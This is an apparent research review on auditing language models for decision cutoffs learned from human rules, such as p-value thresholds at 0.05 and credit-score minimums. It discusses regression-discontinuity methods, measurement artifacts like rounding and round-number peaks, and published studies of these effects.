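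Fable 5.1 did not switch at the true limit, however. Yang and Wang think it may allow a small tolerance, but this is not a general threshold, because the model missed larger violations in other sets. The printed numbers also leave some uncertainty, since a load slightly over the calculated limit may be possible if a reader treats the beam's dimensions as rounded. An auditor testing for a cutoff at 50 percent should therefore state that a ratio of 49.8 percent is exact.

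In the same study, the form of the question hid a threshold. When Anthropic's Opus 5 had to give a full set of engineering results with a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve", it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs, though ten of those 21 replies stated that the load or speed was over the limit. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible, the model rejected all 40 and still accepted every design that was possible. An auditor who finds no jump in long answers should also ask for the decision alone.

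An auditor can create a positive control without any engineering by putting a rule in the prompt. *Test, then Route* (2026) tells the model to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Similarly, an auditor can give the model an invented lender's handbook that sets a minimum score of 637, then confirm that the sweep finds that cutoff.

A stated rule is much easier to detect than a weak habit, so the auditor should also plant small effects. In a study of demographic bias, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) added artificial disparities of known size to models' rankings of emergency patients. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 (interval 0.33 to 0.62) and one of 0.10 as 0.08 (interval −0.07 to 0.22). The second interval includes zero, so the test could not reliably detect an effect that small. In a sweep, an auditor could change a random 10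 percent of denials above a made-up cutoff to approvals and check whether the estimator detects the jump.

### Round numbers and digits in the prompt

In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini which of two stocks to buy if one of them lost money a given percentage of the time, and tried every percentage from 0 to 100. The probability of an answer had prominent peaks at multiples of 10, when it should have changed steadily. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently, but the test is cheap enough to repeat on any model.

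A peak affects only one value, but it can produce a false jump that looks like a cutoff, which changes the level of everything beyond it. Suppose a model approves 50 percent of applicants at every score except 620, where it approves 70 percent. A line fitted to the ten scores from 620 to 629 has a height of 56.9 percent at 620, so the estimated jump is 6.9 points. Leaving out 620 removes this false jump. If the model had a real minimum of 620, the jump would remain, because 619 and 621 are on opposite sides of the minimum.

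Changes in the number of digits may also matter. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) studied how six small open models represent numbers internally, as lists of values computed from the text. The representations of numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were farther apart than the numbers' sizes alone would predict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, allowing for a boundary at 100 improved the fit, measured as a correlation, by 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a control boundary at 150. A change in the number of tokens can't fully explain this, because Llama stores 9 and 10 as one token each and still showed the effect at 10.

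Cacioli's main results concern representations, so they don't prove that decisions jump at those values, but they are a reason to be suspicious of a jump between incomes of $99,999 and $100,000. The right placebos for a jump at age 80 are ages 60, 70 and 90, where the first digit also changes.

A stronger control is to express the same quantity in a form that puts the cutoff at an unremarkable number.

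| Quantity | Cutoff in its usual form | The same value in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | 1,500 grams | 52.9 ounces |
| Creatinine | 3.5 mg/dL | 309 µmol/L |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 40 mg/dL | 14.3 mmol/L |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 50% | $2,150 in debt payments on a monthly income of $4,300 |

For incomes and prices, the auditor can state the amount in another currency, ideally with the exchange rate in the prompt. A credit score has no other unit, but the auditor can write it in words. If the jump stays at the same quantity, the model is probably responding to the quantity. If the jump moves to the nearest round number in the new unit, it is probably an artifact.

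A jump that disappears when the units change is harder to interpret, because the model may still have the rule. It may have learned the rule from texts that always give the weight in grams, as "1,500 grams", and fail to apply it to ounces. Asking the model to convert the value to grams first helps to separate a failure of arithmetic from the absence of a rule. But even a model that converts correctly may apply the rule only when the prompt uses the familiar form.

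### Rounded answers and all-or-nothing scoring

Auditors often ask for a number instead of a decision, such as a risk score or a recommended investment. Models tend to round these. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investments. Without web search, 89 to 100 percent of the allocations were multiples of 5. Ross and Lo measure this with an index:

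b = (share of answers divisible by 5 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80

The index is 0 if multiples of 5 are no more common than chance and 1 if every answer is a multiple of 5. With web search, the share of answers that were multiples of 5 fell to 63–69 percent for the three GPT-5.4 models, which gives an index of 0.54 to 0.61. For the older GPT-4o, the share fell only to 96 percent.

Rounding can make a smooth judgment look like a set of human rules. Suppose a model's recommended stock allocation, before rounding, is 122 minus the client's age, in percent, and the model rounds it to the nearest 5. A client aged 59 receives 65 percent instead of 63, and a client aged 60 receives 60 percent instead of 62. The recommendation drops by 5 points at 60, and again at 65 and 70, as though the model had learned rules about retirement.

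The auditor can smooth out these steps by averaging over clients whose other circumstances raise or lower the ideal share by a few points, because each client's answer then changes at a different age. A real rule at age 60 would still show in the average. The auditor can also ask the model whether the share should be above a given level and use the proportion of "yes" answers.

Asking for more precise numbers may not work. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) found that GPT-4o preferred whole numbers even when the instructions allowed decimals. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models rated their own confidence best on a scale from 0 to 20, and attributed the clustering of their ratings to how common particular numbers are in text. An auditor who can train the model could also add an output that gives a number directly. *DimStance* (2026) found that models adapted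 this way gave much more continuous scores than prompted models, whose answers fell on a coarse grid.

Yes-or-no answers can create steps too. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives the most probable answer, so if the probability of "yes" rises gradually from 49 to 51 percent, the answer flips from "no" to "yes". Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, or reading the probabilities, shows the gradual change.

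Strict scoring has a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) compared language models on tasks where several parts of an answer all had to be correct. The strict score stayed near zero and then jumped at one model, while a partial-credit score rose smoothly. If the parts are independent and each is right with probability q, all k parts are right with probability q^k. With ten parts, raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the strict score from 11 to 35 percent. An auditor who counts a loan decision only when the approval, amount and interest rate all match a template could exaggerate a small change in the same way.

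### Wording and response format

Vohra and Ravikiran tested how much the form of an audit affects its result. They gave five models the same hiring, lending and medical profiles under different names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants in ratings but penalized some of them in rankings. In 40,726 requests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal.

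They found that models favored whichever candidate came first in the list by 0.11 places on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect they measured in the rankings. When the candidates in a list were identical except for their names, the models gave them all the same rank. When asked afterward, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. A sweep that showed a model two copies of one applicant, with scores of 619 and 620, would probably have the same problem, which is another reason to put each version in a separate conversation.

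Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported an effect that wasn't there. Rewording the instructions seemed to turn a small advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But in the reworded requests, the Black names were on different, weaker applications than the white names. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points. An auditor could make the same mistake in a sweep by testing each score on a different random set of applicants to save money, so every applicant should appear at every score and in every wording.

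## Cutoffs found in language models

The best-documented cutoff in language models comes from statistics. A *p-value* measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, or sometimes 0.10. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence, but many researchers treat the first as showing an effect and the second as showing none, a habit critics call dichotomania. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether language models do the same.

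### Three questions about p-values

The three questions came from McShane and Gal, who had already put them to human researchers. Each describes an invented experiment, and only the p-value changes between versions. The description question gives the average survival after diagnosis for two groups of cancer patients, 8.2 months and 7.5 months, and asks which group lived longer. The answer depends only on the averages, so the p-value is irrelevant. The prediction question says that 52 percent of patients recovered on Drug A and 44 percent on Drug B, and asks whether a new patient is more likely to recover with Drug A. The decision question asks which of the two drugs doctors should prescribe.

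If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55 percent at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45 percent at 0.051. A cautious reader might choose the option "it cannot be determined" on the prediction question, but has no good reason to choose it at 0.051 and not at 0.049.

In August and September 2024, McShane and colleagues asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the questions 100 times at each of ten p-values. The table shows how many times out of 100 a model chose Group A or Drug A. The description question had two versions, and in one of them every answer option included a reminder that the question concerned only the patients in the study.

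| Question | Model | p = 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 18 | 0 |
| Prediction | Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decision | GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decision | GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 36 |
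| Decision | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Description, no reminder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description, reminder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Description, reminder | Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 100 | 41 | 56 | 72 |
| Description, reminder | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 100 |

On the prediction question, nine of the 12 models chose Drug A at least 30 percentage points less often at 0.051 than at 0.049, and six did so on the decision question. Human researchers had also shown a weaker effect when asked about a decision.

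GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the prediction question changed completely between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 and not at all between the other values in the table. A gradual slope can't explain this pattern. The study had no placebo pairs, such as 0.039 and 0.041, to test whether a model reacts whenever the second decimal changes. But the models' explanations make this unlikely. GPT-4o, for example, justified its answers by noting which side of 0.05 the p-value was on.

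Some of the drops did not occur at either conventional threshold. On the prediction question, GPT-4o mini chose Drug A 99 times at 0.051 and 18 times at 0.099. On the decision question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 99 to 0 over the same range. These drops could be jumps at some other value or steep slopes.

Other results were erratic. With the reminder, Claude 3 Opus became less accurate at 0.05, as expected, but more accurate as the p-value rose further. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 59 times at 0.099 and 100 times at 0.101, a 41-point jump in the wrong direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 258 times out of 6,000 that the group with the higher average had lived for less time. An auditor who tested one model with one wording could therefore find a large jump near a well-known threshold, even though the jump had nothing to do with how people use that threshold.

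The reminder also affected some models much more than it affected people. It removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump entirely, whereas it had made little difference to human researchers. The models had evidently learned the human threshold, but not the exact circumstances in which people misapply it.

### Warnings against the threshold

McShane and colleagues tried to correct the models by adding guidance from the American Statistical Association to the prompt. One version included all six principles from the association's 2016 statement on p-values, and the other included only the principle that conclusions should not depend solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The table shows how often each model chose Drug A in the prediction question at p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. The last row is for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 that the researchers added later.

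| Model | No guidance | Six principles | One principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 and 100 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 and 99 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 13 |
| GPT-4o | 100 and 31 | 100 and 3 | 99 and 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 and 0 | 100 and 1 | 100 and 37 |

The guidance created a jump at a p-value of 0.05 in Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which had shown almost none without it. With the single principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing Drug A even at 0.01, which removed the jump only because the model no longer responded to the evidence. McShane and colleagues suggest that mentioning p-values and thresholds may lead a model to give them more weight. The guidance helped o3-mini somewhat, especially on the description question. In prompts without the reminder, adding the single principle raised its correct answers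 at a p-value of 0.099 from 16 to 87.

An auditor's prompt that names the suspected rule may itself produce the jump it is meant to test for. McShane and colleagues also found that, in a handful of trials with no p-value, the models' explanations still mentioned statistical significance unprompted.

These results describe language models of 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old. More capable models did not obviously do better at the time. On the decision question, o3-mini chose Drug A only 18 times at 0.051, compared with 99 for GPT-4o. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates, based on few models, that newer models may imitate people better, including their mistakes. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

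Nobody seems to have published a replication on the models of 2026. The closest work is *When Stability Fails*, which used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its prompts included the significance cutoff to apply when selecting genes, so it tested whether the models follow a stated cutoff, not whether they have learned one from their training text.

### Credit scores in mortgage audits

No lending study has found a cutoff as clear as the one at 0.05. Several research teams have tested whether language models treat racial or other groups differently when deciding on loans. They therefore varied names, neighborhoods or group labels carefully, but varied credit scores coarsely or not at all.

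The most relevant results come from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026). They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27 percent of those with typically white names.

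Tripathy and Buckmann also plotted approvals by credit score. The model's preference for approval over denial, measured in log-odds, was negative at low scores. Both this preference and the approval rate rose steadily from about 600. They do not describe a step. US lenders also become much less likely to deny applicants above a score of about 600, but the change in the model is a kink at most, and a model with a general idea of good and bad credit could produce it without having learned any lender's minimum.

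The design could easily have missed a jump at 620, the former minimum score for loans sold to Fannie Mae. The prompt gave each applicant's score as one of 20 ranges, such as 300 to 349, so the model never had to distinguish 619 from 620. If the 1,500 pairs were spread evenly, each range had about 75 pairs. The second application in a pair adds almost no information about the effect of the score, because the model decided both the same way in all but 22 pairs. With approval rates near 27 percent, comparing two neighboring ranges would reliably detect only a difference in approval rates of about 20 percentage points or more.

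Tripathy and Buckmann also tested Gemma before *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This version approved every application, which they attribute to a bias toward the letter A, the code for approval. Its training text may well have included lenders' minimums, but this prompt would not have revealed them.

Other audits say even less about cutoffs:

- Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, varied the credit score in a simple prompt. The model was more confident about approving Black applicants than white ones at scores below 600, and the two curves converged as scores approached 650. They describe the bias as most apparent around the thresholds for fair and good credit. But a gap between groups can close without either group's curve jumping, for example because the model becomes confident about everyone.
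- Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, changed both race and credit score in real applications. Their models recommended more denials for Black applicants, especially at lower scores. The later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), reports that recommendations made without information on race correlate strongly with real lenders' decisions. A smooth response to the same risks would also produce that correlation.
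- *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) gave every loan applicant a score of 680, so it can't reveal a cutoff in the score.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 8,373 real loan applications from 2023. They submitted each application twice, changing only the description of the neighborhood. The prompts had no credit scores because the public records don't contain them. They did include the debt-to-income ratio, for which lenders have a well-documented limit around 50 percent, but the study compares denial rates only by neighborhood, not by debt ratio.

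Someone could reanalyze the answers for a jump at 50 percent, although the public records group ratios above 50 into bands. The sample is also limited to applications that lenders had denied. The models were often more lenient. For example, Llama-3.1-8B denied 34.0 percent of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York when the prompt placed them in a mostly white neighborhood.

The models also gave different reasons than the lenders did. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues divided the number of reasons the model and the lender shared by the number that either gave. This overlap averaged between 0.21 and 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. Some mismatch was inevitable because the lenders had seen credit scores and the models had not. However, one finance-trained model often cited credit history although the prompt contained none, and it did so more often for minority neighborhoods in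 seven of 15 comparisons. Such a model is probably not reproducing the lenders' rules very closely.

None of these audits shows a jump at a score that human lenders use, but they couldn't have ruled one out. Future studies should also name the human cutoff in advance, because lenders have used several. LendingClub's minimum in 2012 was 660, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). An auditor who accepted any lender's minimum could find a match for a jump at almost any round number between 600 and 700.

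### Age, blood pressure and moral opinions

Studies of other quantities have similar gaps. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested whether models that take spoken input recommend surgery less often for older patients. Qwen2.5-3B showed the largest difference, recommending surgery for 85.3 percent of young patients and 73.5 percent of elderly ones. Comparing two broad age groups can't show whether recommendations decline gradually with age or drop at 80, as rates of bypass surgery by human doctors appear to.

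In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues collected data that come closer to a sweep. They asked seven models to predict heart disease for 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They did the same for income, using 1,920 combinations of age and education, and for house prices. They were studying the models' explanations and don't report whether predictions change at clinical cutoffs.

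A reanalysis would face two problems. For each sex, the heart disease grid has 968 combinations of the other three inputs, or roughly ten values per input, so neighboring blood pressures are far apart. Six of the seven models also ran at a temperature of zero, which can make a gradual change look like a step.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest to a discontinuity estimate. It measures how far models shift their moral judgments toward an opinion in the prompt, fits two connected lines to the size of that shift against the opinion's distance, and estimates where the slope changes. The shift typically begins to shrink at a distance of about 3 and is close to zero by about 4. For two of the eight models, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, the connected lines fit no better than a single straight line. The method detects changes in slope rather than jumps, and no institution decides cases by distance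 between opinions.

No published study appears to have applied a full regression discontinuity estimator to a language model's decisions. Comparing 0.049 with 0.051 is a simple version of the idea. It is still largely unknown whether language models have inherited human cutoffs for credit scores, ages, grades, blood pressure and legal limits.

### Asking a model for its cutoff

It would save a lot of work if an auditor could simply ask a model where its decision changes. Mayne and colleagues tested a version of this. After each prediction, they asked the model to change the case so that it would have predicted the opposite. They then submitted the changed case in a new conversation to see whether the prediction really flipped. Because they already had the model's prediction for every case in the grid, they could also find the nearest case that would have flipped it:

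excess distance = distance to the proposed case − distance to the nearest case that flips the prediction

The distance measure runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite corners of the grid.

Suppose a model deciding on loans denies an applicant with a score of 600 and would approve the same applicant at 620. If the model says it would have approved a score of 750, that is true but reveals little about the cutoff. An answer of 610 would be false, because the model would still deny the applicant at that score.

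The models made both kinds of error. By default, they found a nearest case that flipped their prediction only 2.89 percent of the time, averaged over the seven models and three data sets. OpenAI's o3 always proposed changes that flipped its prediction, but the changes were larger than needed by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to change a house's features so that the house would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the grid 46 percent of the time.

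When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models found one 14.9 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any data set. Many of the proposed changes were now too small, and on the income data the share that flipped the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent.

The models failed even though they had a stable boundary to report. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and its predictions varied only in a narrow region. Of the proposals that originally failed, 91.4 percent failed under all 50 wordings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. A question about one number would also be easier than one about two to four inputs at once.

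Asking a model which cutoffs it uses may work better when the rule is famous. GPT-4o cited 0.05 when explaining its predictions, and its predictions did change there. But when asked what to prescribe, it still chose Drug A 99 times out of 100 at 0.051, so we can't tell which decisions depend on a cutoff just because a model knows it.

A related question is whether models know which factor matters most to them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers then estimated each attribute's actual weight from other choices by the same model:

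log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here each d is option A's level on one attribute minus option B's, and each β is that attribute's weight. The attribute whose term most strongly favors the predicted choice counts as the actual driver. This regression correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the model named the actual driver only 61.0 percent of the time.

The gap partly reflects how Freedman and Toni define the driver. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, its driver favors the option the model rejected, so it can't match a reason the model gives for its actual choice. Agreement could therefore hardly exceed 80.4 percent, and among correctly predicted choices it was probably closer to 76 percent. But some matches were easy because only one or two attributes favored the chosen option. Models seldom named an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as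 the symmetry of a drug's packaging. Their answers can help researchers choose which inputs to sweep, but the experiment doesn't test for cutoffs because the regression assumes that moving from low to medium matters as much as moving from medium to high.

### Telling a model its cutoff

Models can also fail to apply a threshold stated in the prompt. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) told models to recommend emergency care only if the probability that a patient needed it reached a stated threshold, then worked out the threshold implied by their decisions. With reasoning turned off, the implied thresholds generally stayed in a narrow, fairly low range even as the stated threshold rose.

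*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found something similar in small open models that had to either give an answer or withhold it. The prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct and the minimum probability for giving it. When the stated minimum rose by 40 percentage points, the effective minimum rose by only 7 to 31 points in two model families, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and fell in a third family. The models' rate of answering changed gradually with the stated probability rather than jumping at a cutoff. Some models followed the stated minimum more closely when the prompt contained the numbers but no question to answer.

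A sweep may fail to find the minimum score in an invented lender's handbook because the model isn't applying it, which complicates using the handbook as a positive control. The auditor can ask the model directly whether a score of 636 meets a minimum of 637. If it answers correctly but still approves an applicant with 636, the problem is more likely in how the model makes the decision than in the sweep.

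## From a jump in the model to a human rule

An auditor who finds a jump at a credit score of 620 in a lending model may want to conclude that lenders used 620 as a minimum. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The jump is in the model's behavior, not in the way the auditor measured it.
2. The model learned the jump from data. Neither the type of model nor one lucky fit produced it.
3. The data jump there because people decided cases differently on the two sides, not because of nature or record-keeping.
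4. Those people were following an institution's rule, not separate personal habits.
5. The model absorbed the rule silently, and did not read it in a guideline or in the prompt.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each one is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

### Measurement and fitting

A model whose preference rises smoothly can still give answers that jump, for instance at a temperature of zero. Alpay and Alakkad prove that a score with a pass mark jumps when the underlying quantity crosses the mark, however gradually that quantity changes. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage audit has such a pass mark, because they counted an approval whenever the log-odds of approval over denial were positive.

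The auditor should therefore look for the jump in the margin. If a model returns only final decisions, the auditor can change the applicant's income instead. A higher income raises the whole margin, so a false jump moves to a lower credit score, while a real minimum stays at 620. With decisions about only one applicant, the auditor can conclude only that higher scores help the applicant.

To check the second premise, an auditor of an additive model can refit it on new samples and on artificial outcomes that have no jump, and can also fit other types of model. But an auditor who requires every type of model to show the jump could reject a real one. *Random Planted Forest* (2020) compared three methods on small simulated data sets whose true curves had a jump. Only one captured the jump well, and boosted trees were among the two that didn't, even though they can represent jumps.

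People outside the developer usually can't retrain a large language model, but Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, show how a proper test would work. They finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times with different random seeds. They then tested the finetuned models for 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, and the seed made a small difference. The same design could show whether a cutoff still appears with a new seed and whether it came from the pretraining data or the instruction data.

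If the auditor has one fixed model and cannot retrain it, the jump is only weak evidence about lenders. It is still a real feature of that model and affects applicants with scores near 620.

### Nature, records and decisions

A jump at some blood value might come from a change in patients' risk or in the records, rather than from a human rule. The most direct way to show that a rule is responsible is to find the same jump in records of the decisions. Another is to compare places with different rules. If deaths drop at a value of 5 in hospitals that treat from 5, and at 6 in hospitals that treat from 6, a natural change in risk is very unlikely to be the cause.

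Looking for a matching threshold in the medical literature is an unreliable way to identify the human rule behind a jump, because published thresholds conflict with one another. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, studied why they conflict. If risk rises steadily, almost any cut near the middle of a group of patients separates a high-risk half from a low-risk half.

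The tables in the *Correction* to that paper, for example, list 20 studies of BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. The thresholds tested ranged from 33.3 to 800 ng/L, and 19 of the 20 were statistically significant. In nine studies, the threshold was the median BNP level of the study's own patients. A jump at 257 ng/L in a hospital model would be within 4 ng/L of three published thresholds, but the match would be almost no evidence that the jump reflects a human rule.

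Without decision records or a comparison between places, the auditor has found an unexplained discontinuity in the data.

### Rules and shared habits

Decisions can also jump where no institution has a policy. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,718 American patients aged 79 with 2,586 aged 80, all with stage I or II cancer. Of the 79-year-olds, 50.3 percent received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1 percent of the 80-year-olds. The regression discontinuity estimate of the drop was 4.7 percentage points, and there was no significant jump at 60 or 70. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to left-digit bias, which may also explain the fall in bypass surgery at 80.

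The evidence is not very strong, since the bias-corrected estimate had a p-value of 0.09. Some patients also refused chemotherapy, including 14 percent of the 79-year-olds and 18 percent of the 80-year-olds. Refusals could account for anything from half to three-quarters of the drop, depending on whether those percentages refer to all patients or only to the untreated ones. A model trained on these records could learn a jump at 80 that came largely from patients' decisions, without any hospital having adopted a cutoff at that age.

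These habits can be widespread. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* cites similar findings for kidney transplants and gallbladder surgery, so many hospitals could show the same jump even if none of them has an age limit.

One way to tell whether a jump comes from a habit or a rule is to check when it appears. In *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, Shurtz (2022) studied visits to Israeli primary care doctors around the birthdays when patients reached an age ending in zero. Doctors were more likely to order basic tests just after such a birthday, but only for unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care. There was no jump in ordinary visits, where a clinic's testing policy would probably have produced one too.

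Differences between institutions also help distinguish a policy from a habit. If one hospital's decisions change at 75 and another's at 80, each probably has its own policy, whereas a change at 80 everywhere fits a common habit or a national guideline. A policy also starts on a particular date, so it helps to check when the jump first appeared. The size of the jump is a poor guide, since an official guideline raised statin prescribing in Britain by only 9 percentage points.

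In a language model, the size of a jump may be even less informative. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips, using several biased coins. The models learned the direction of each bias but exaggerated it. They gave a coin that landed heads 70 percent of the time about an 82 percent chance of heads, and a 30 percent coin about a 17 percent chance. If a model distorted loan decisions in the same way, and lenders approved 30 percent of applicants below a score and 70 percent above it, the model would show a jump of about 65 points instead of 40, making a loose habit look like a fairly strict rule.

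If nobody can compare institutions or dates, the auditor can still say that human decisions change at 80. That may be all a patient needs to know, but it doesn't justify accusing a hospital of having an age limit.

### Knowing a rule and absorbing it

A hospital risk model that receives only numbers can't learn a guideline from its text, but a language model's training data often includes the guideline itself. When a language model denies a loan applicant with a credit score of 619 and approves the same applicant at 620, it may be applying a published minimum that it learned from text.

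The definition of an inherited rule covers this case, because a handbook in the training text is also a trace of the rule. But if the model learned the rule from a handbook, finding it in the model shows only that somebody wrote it down, which the auditor could have learned more easily from the handbook. The rule is evidence of what lenders did only if the model learned it from their decisions without seeing it stated. The difference may also matter for correcting the model, since telling it that the rule has been abolished seems more likely to work if it learned the rule from a written statement.

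The best test cases are rules whose written and actual cutoffs differ. In the South African HIV program, the guideline set a CD4 count of 350, but treatment appeared to change at 355. If a language model trained on that program's patient notes had its jump at 355, the guideline could not be the source. In US mortgage lending, the well-known debt-ratio limit of 43 percent barely affected decisions, while a limit of 50 percent had a large effect. A model with a jump only at 43 is probably reproducing text about the limit. A jump at 50 is harder to interpret, because people have written about that limit too.

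Asking the model to state the rule doesn't settle the matter, because a model can state a rule that never appeared in its training text. In another experiment, *Connecting the Dots* trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names. One, a numeric cutoff, returned "True" for numbers of 3 or more. No training example defined a function, yet the model could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as between condos or between loans, according to random weights, and the model could then report those weights accurately.

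The rule may also come from the prompt. Some systems retrieve similar past cases and add them to each request, so a jump in the system's decisions could come from those cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) measures this by changing the recorded outcomes of the past cases. It defines two effects:

L = approval rate when the past cases carry the label "approve" − approval rate when they carry "deny"

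F = approval rate after unlabeled cases whose facts favor approval − approval rate after unlabeled cases whose facts favor denial

L measures the influence of the recorded decisions and F the influence of the facts. An auditor looking for a cutoff could flip the outcomes of retrieved cases on either side of 620 and see whether the jump reverses, or turn retrieval off. The study also found that four decisions are too few to identify a borderline applicant. It selected 65 requests as close calls because the model had approved each in 25 to 75 percent of four decisions, but only 24 stayed in that range over 34 further decisions on each request.

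If the training text is secret and the written cutoff is the same as the actual one, the auditor can't tell whether the fifth premise is true. The auditor can report that the model reproduces the rule, but not how the model learned it.

### Where language models' decision biases come from

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy human behavior from text even when the text calls that behavior a bias. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a series of coin-flip bets, such as winning $6 or losing $5, and estimated how heavily each model weighed a loss compared with an equal gain, where 1 means equal weight. Before the bets, the models read either nothing or the abstract of one of three scientific reviews of loss aversion.

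| Abstract in the prompt | Weight of losses reported for people | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Almost no loss aversion | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without an abstract, GPT-4o's value was 1.09. In a related experiment, an invented study with 43 people influenced the models about as much as one with 10,583.

The researchers suggest that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. However, they put the text in the prompt, so the experiments don't show that training on the same papers has this effect. In the prompt for the abstracts, they also told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to copy it.

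Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, traced biases through the stages of training. They wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a bias "deep" if one answer dominates in both conditions, and "shallow" if it dominates only in the direct requests. Only about a quarter of the biases were deep.

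In the open model Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests that revealed a deep bias rose from 9.8 percent after pretraining to 12.6 percent at the end of all training, while the share that revealed a shallow bias rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. For example, the instruction-tuned model gave 42 as its random number 73 percent of the time, but only 13 percent in scenarios such as filling in a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues found a tuning example in which the assistant offers 42, but they could trace only a small fraction of the model's 1,590 biases to a single example.

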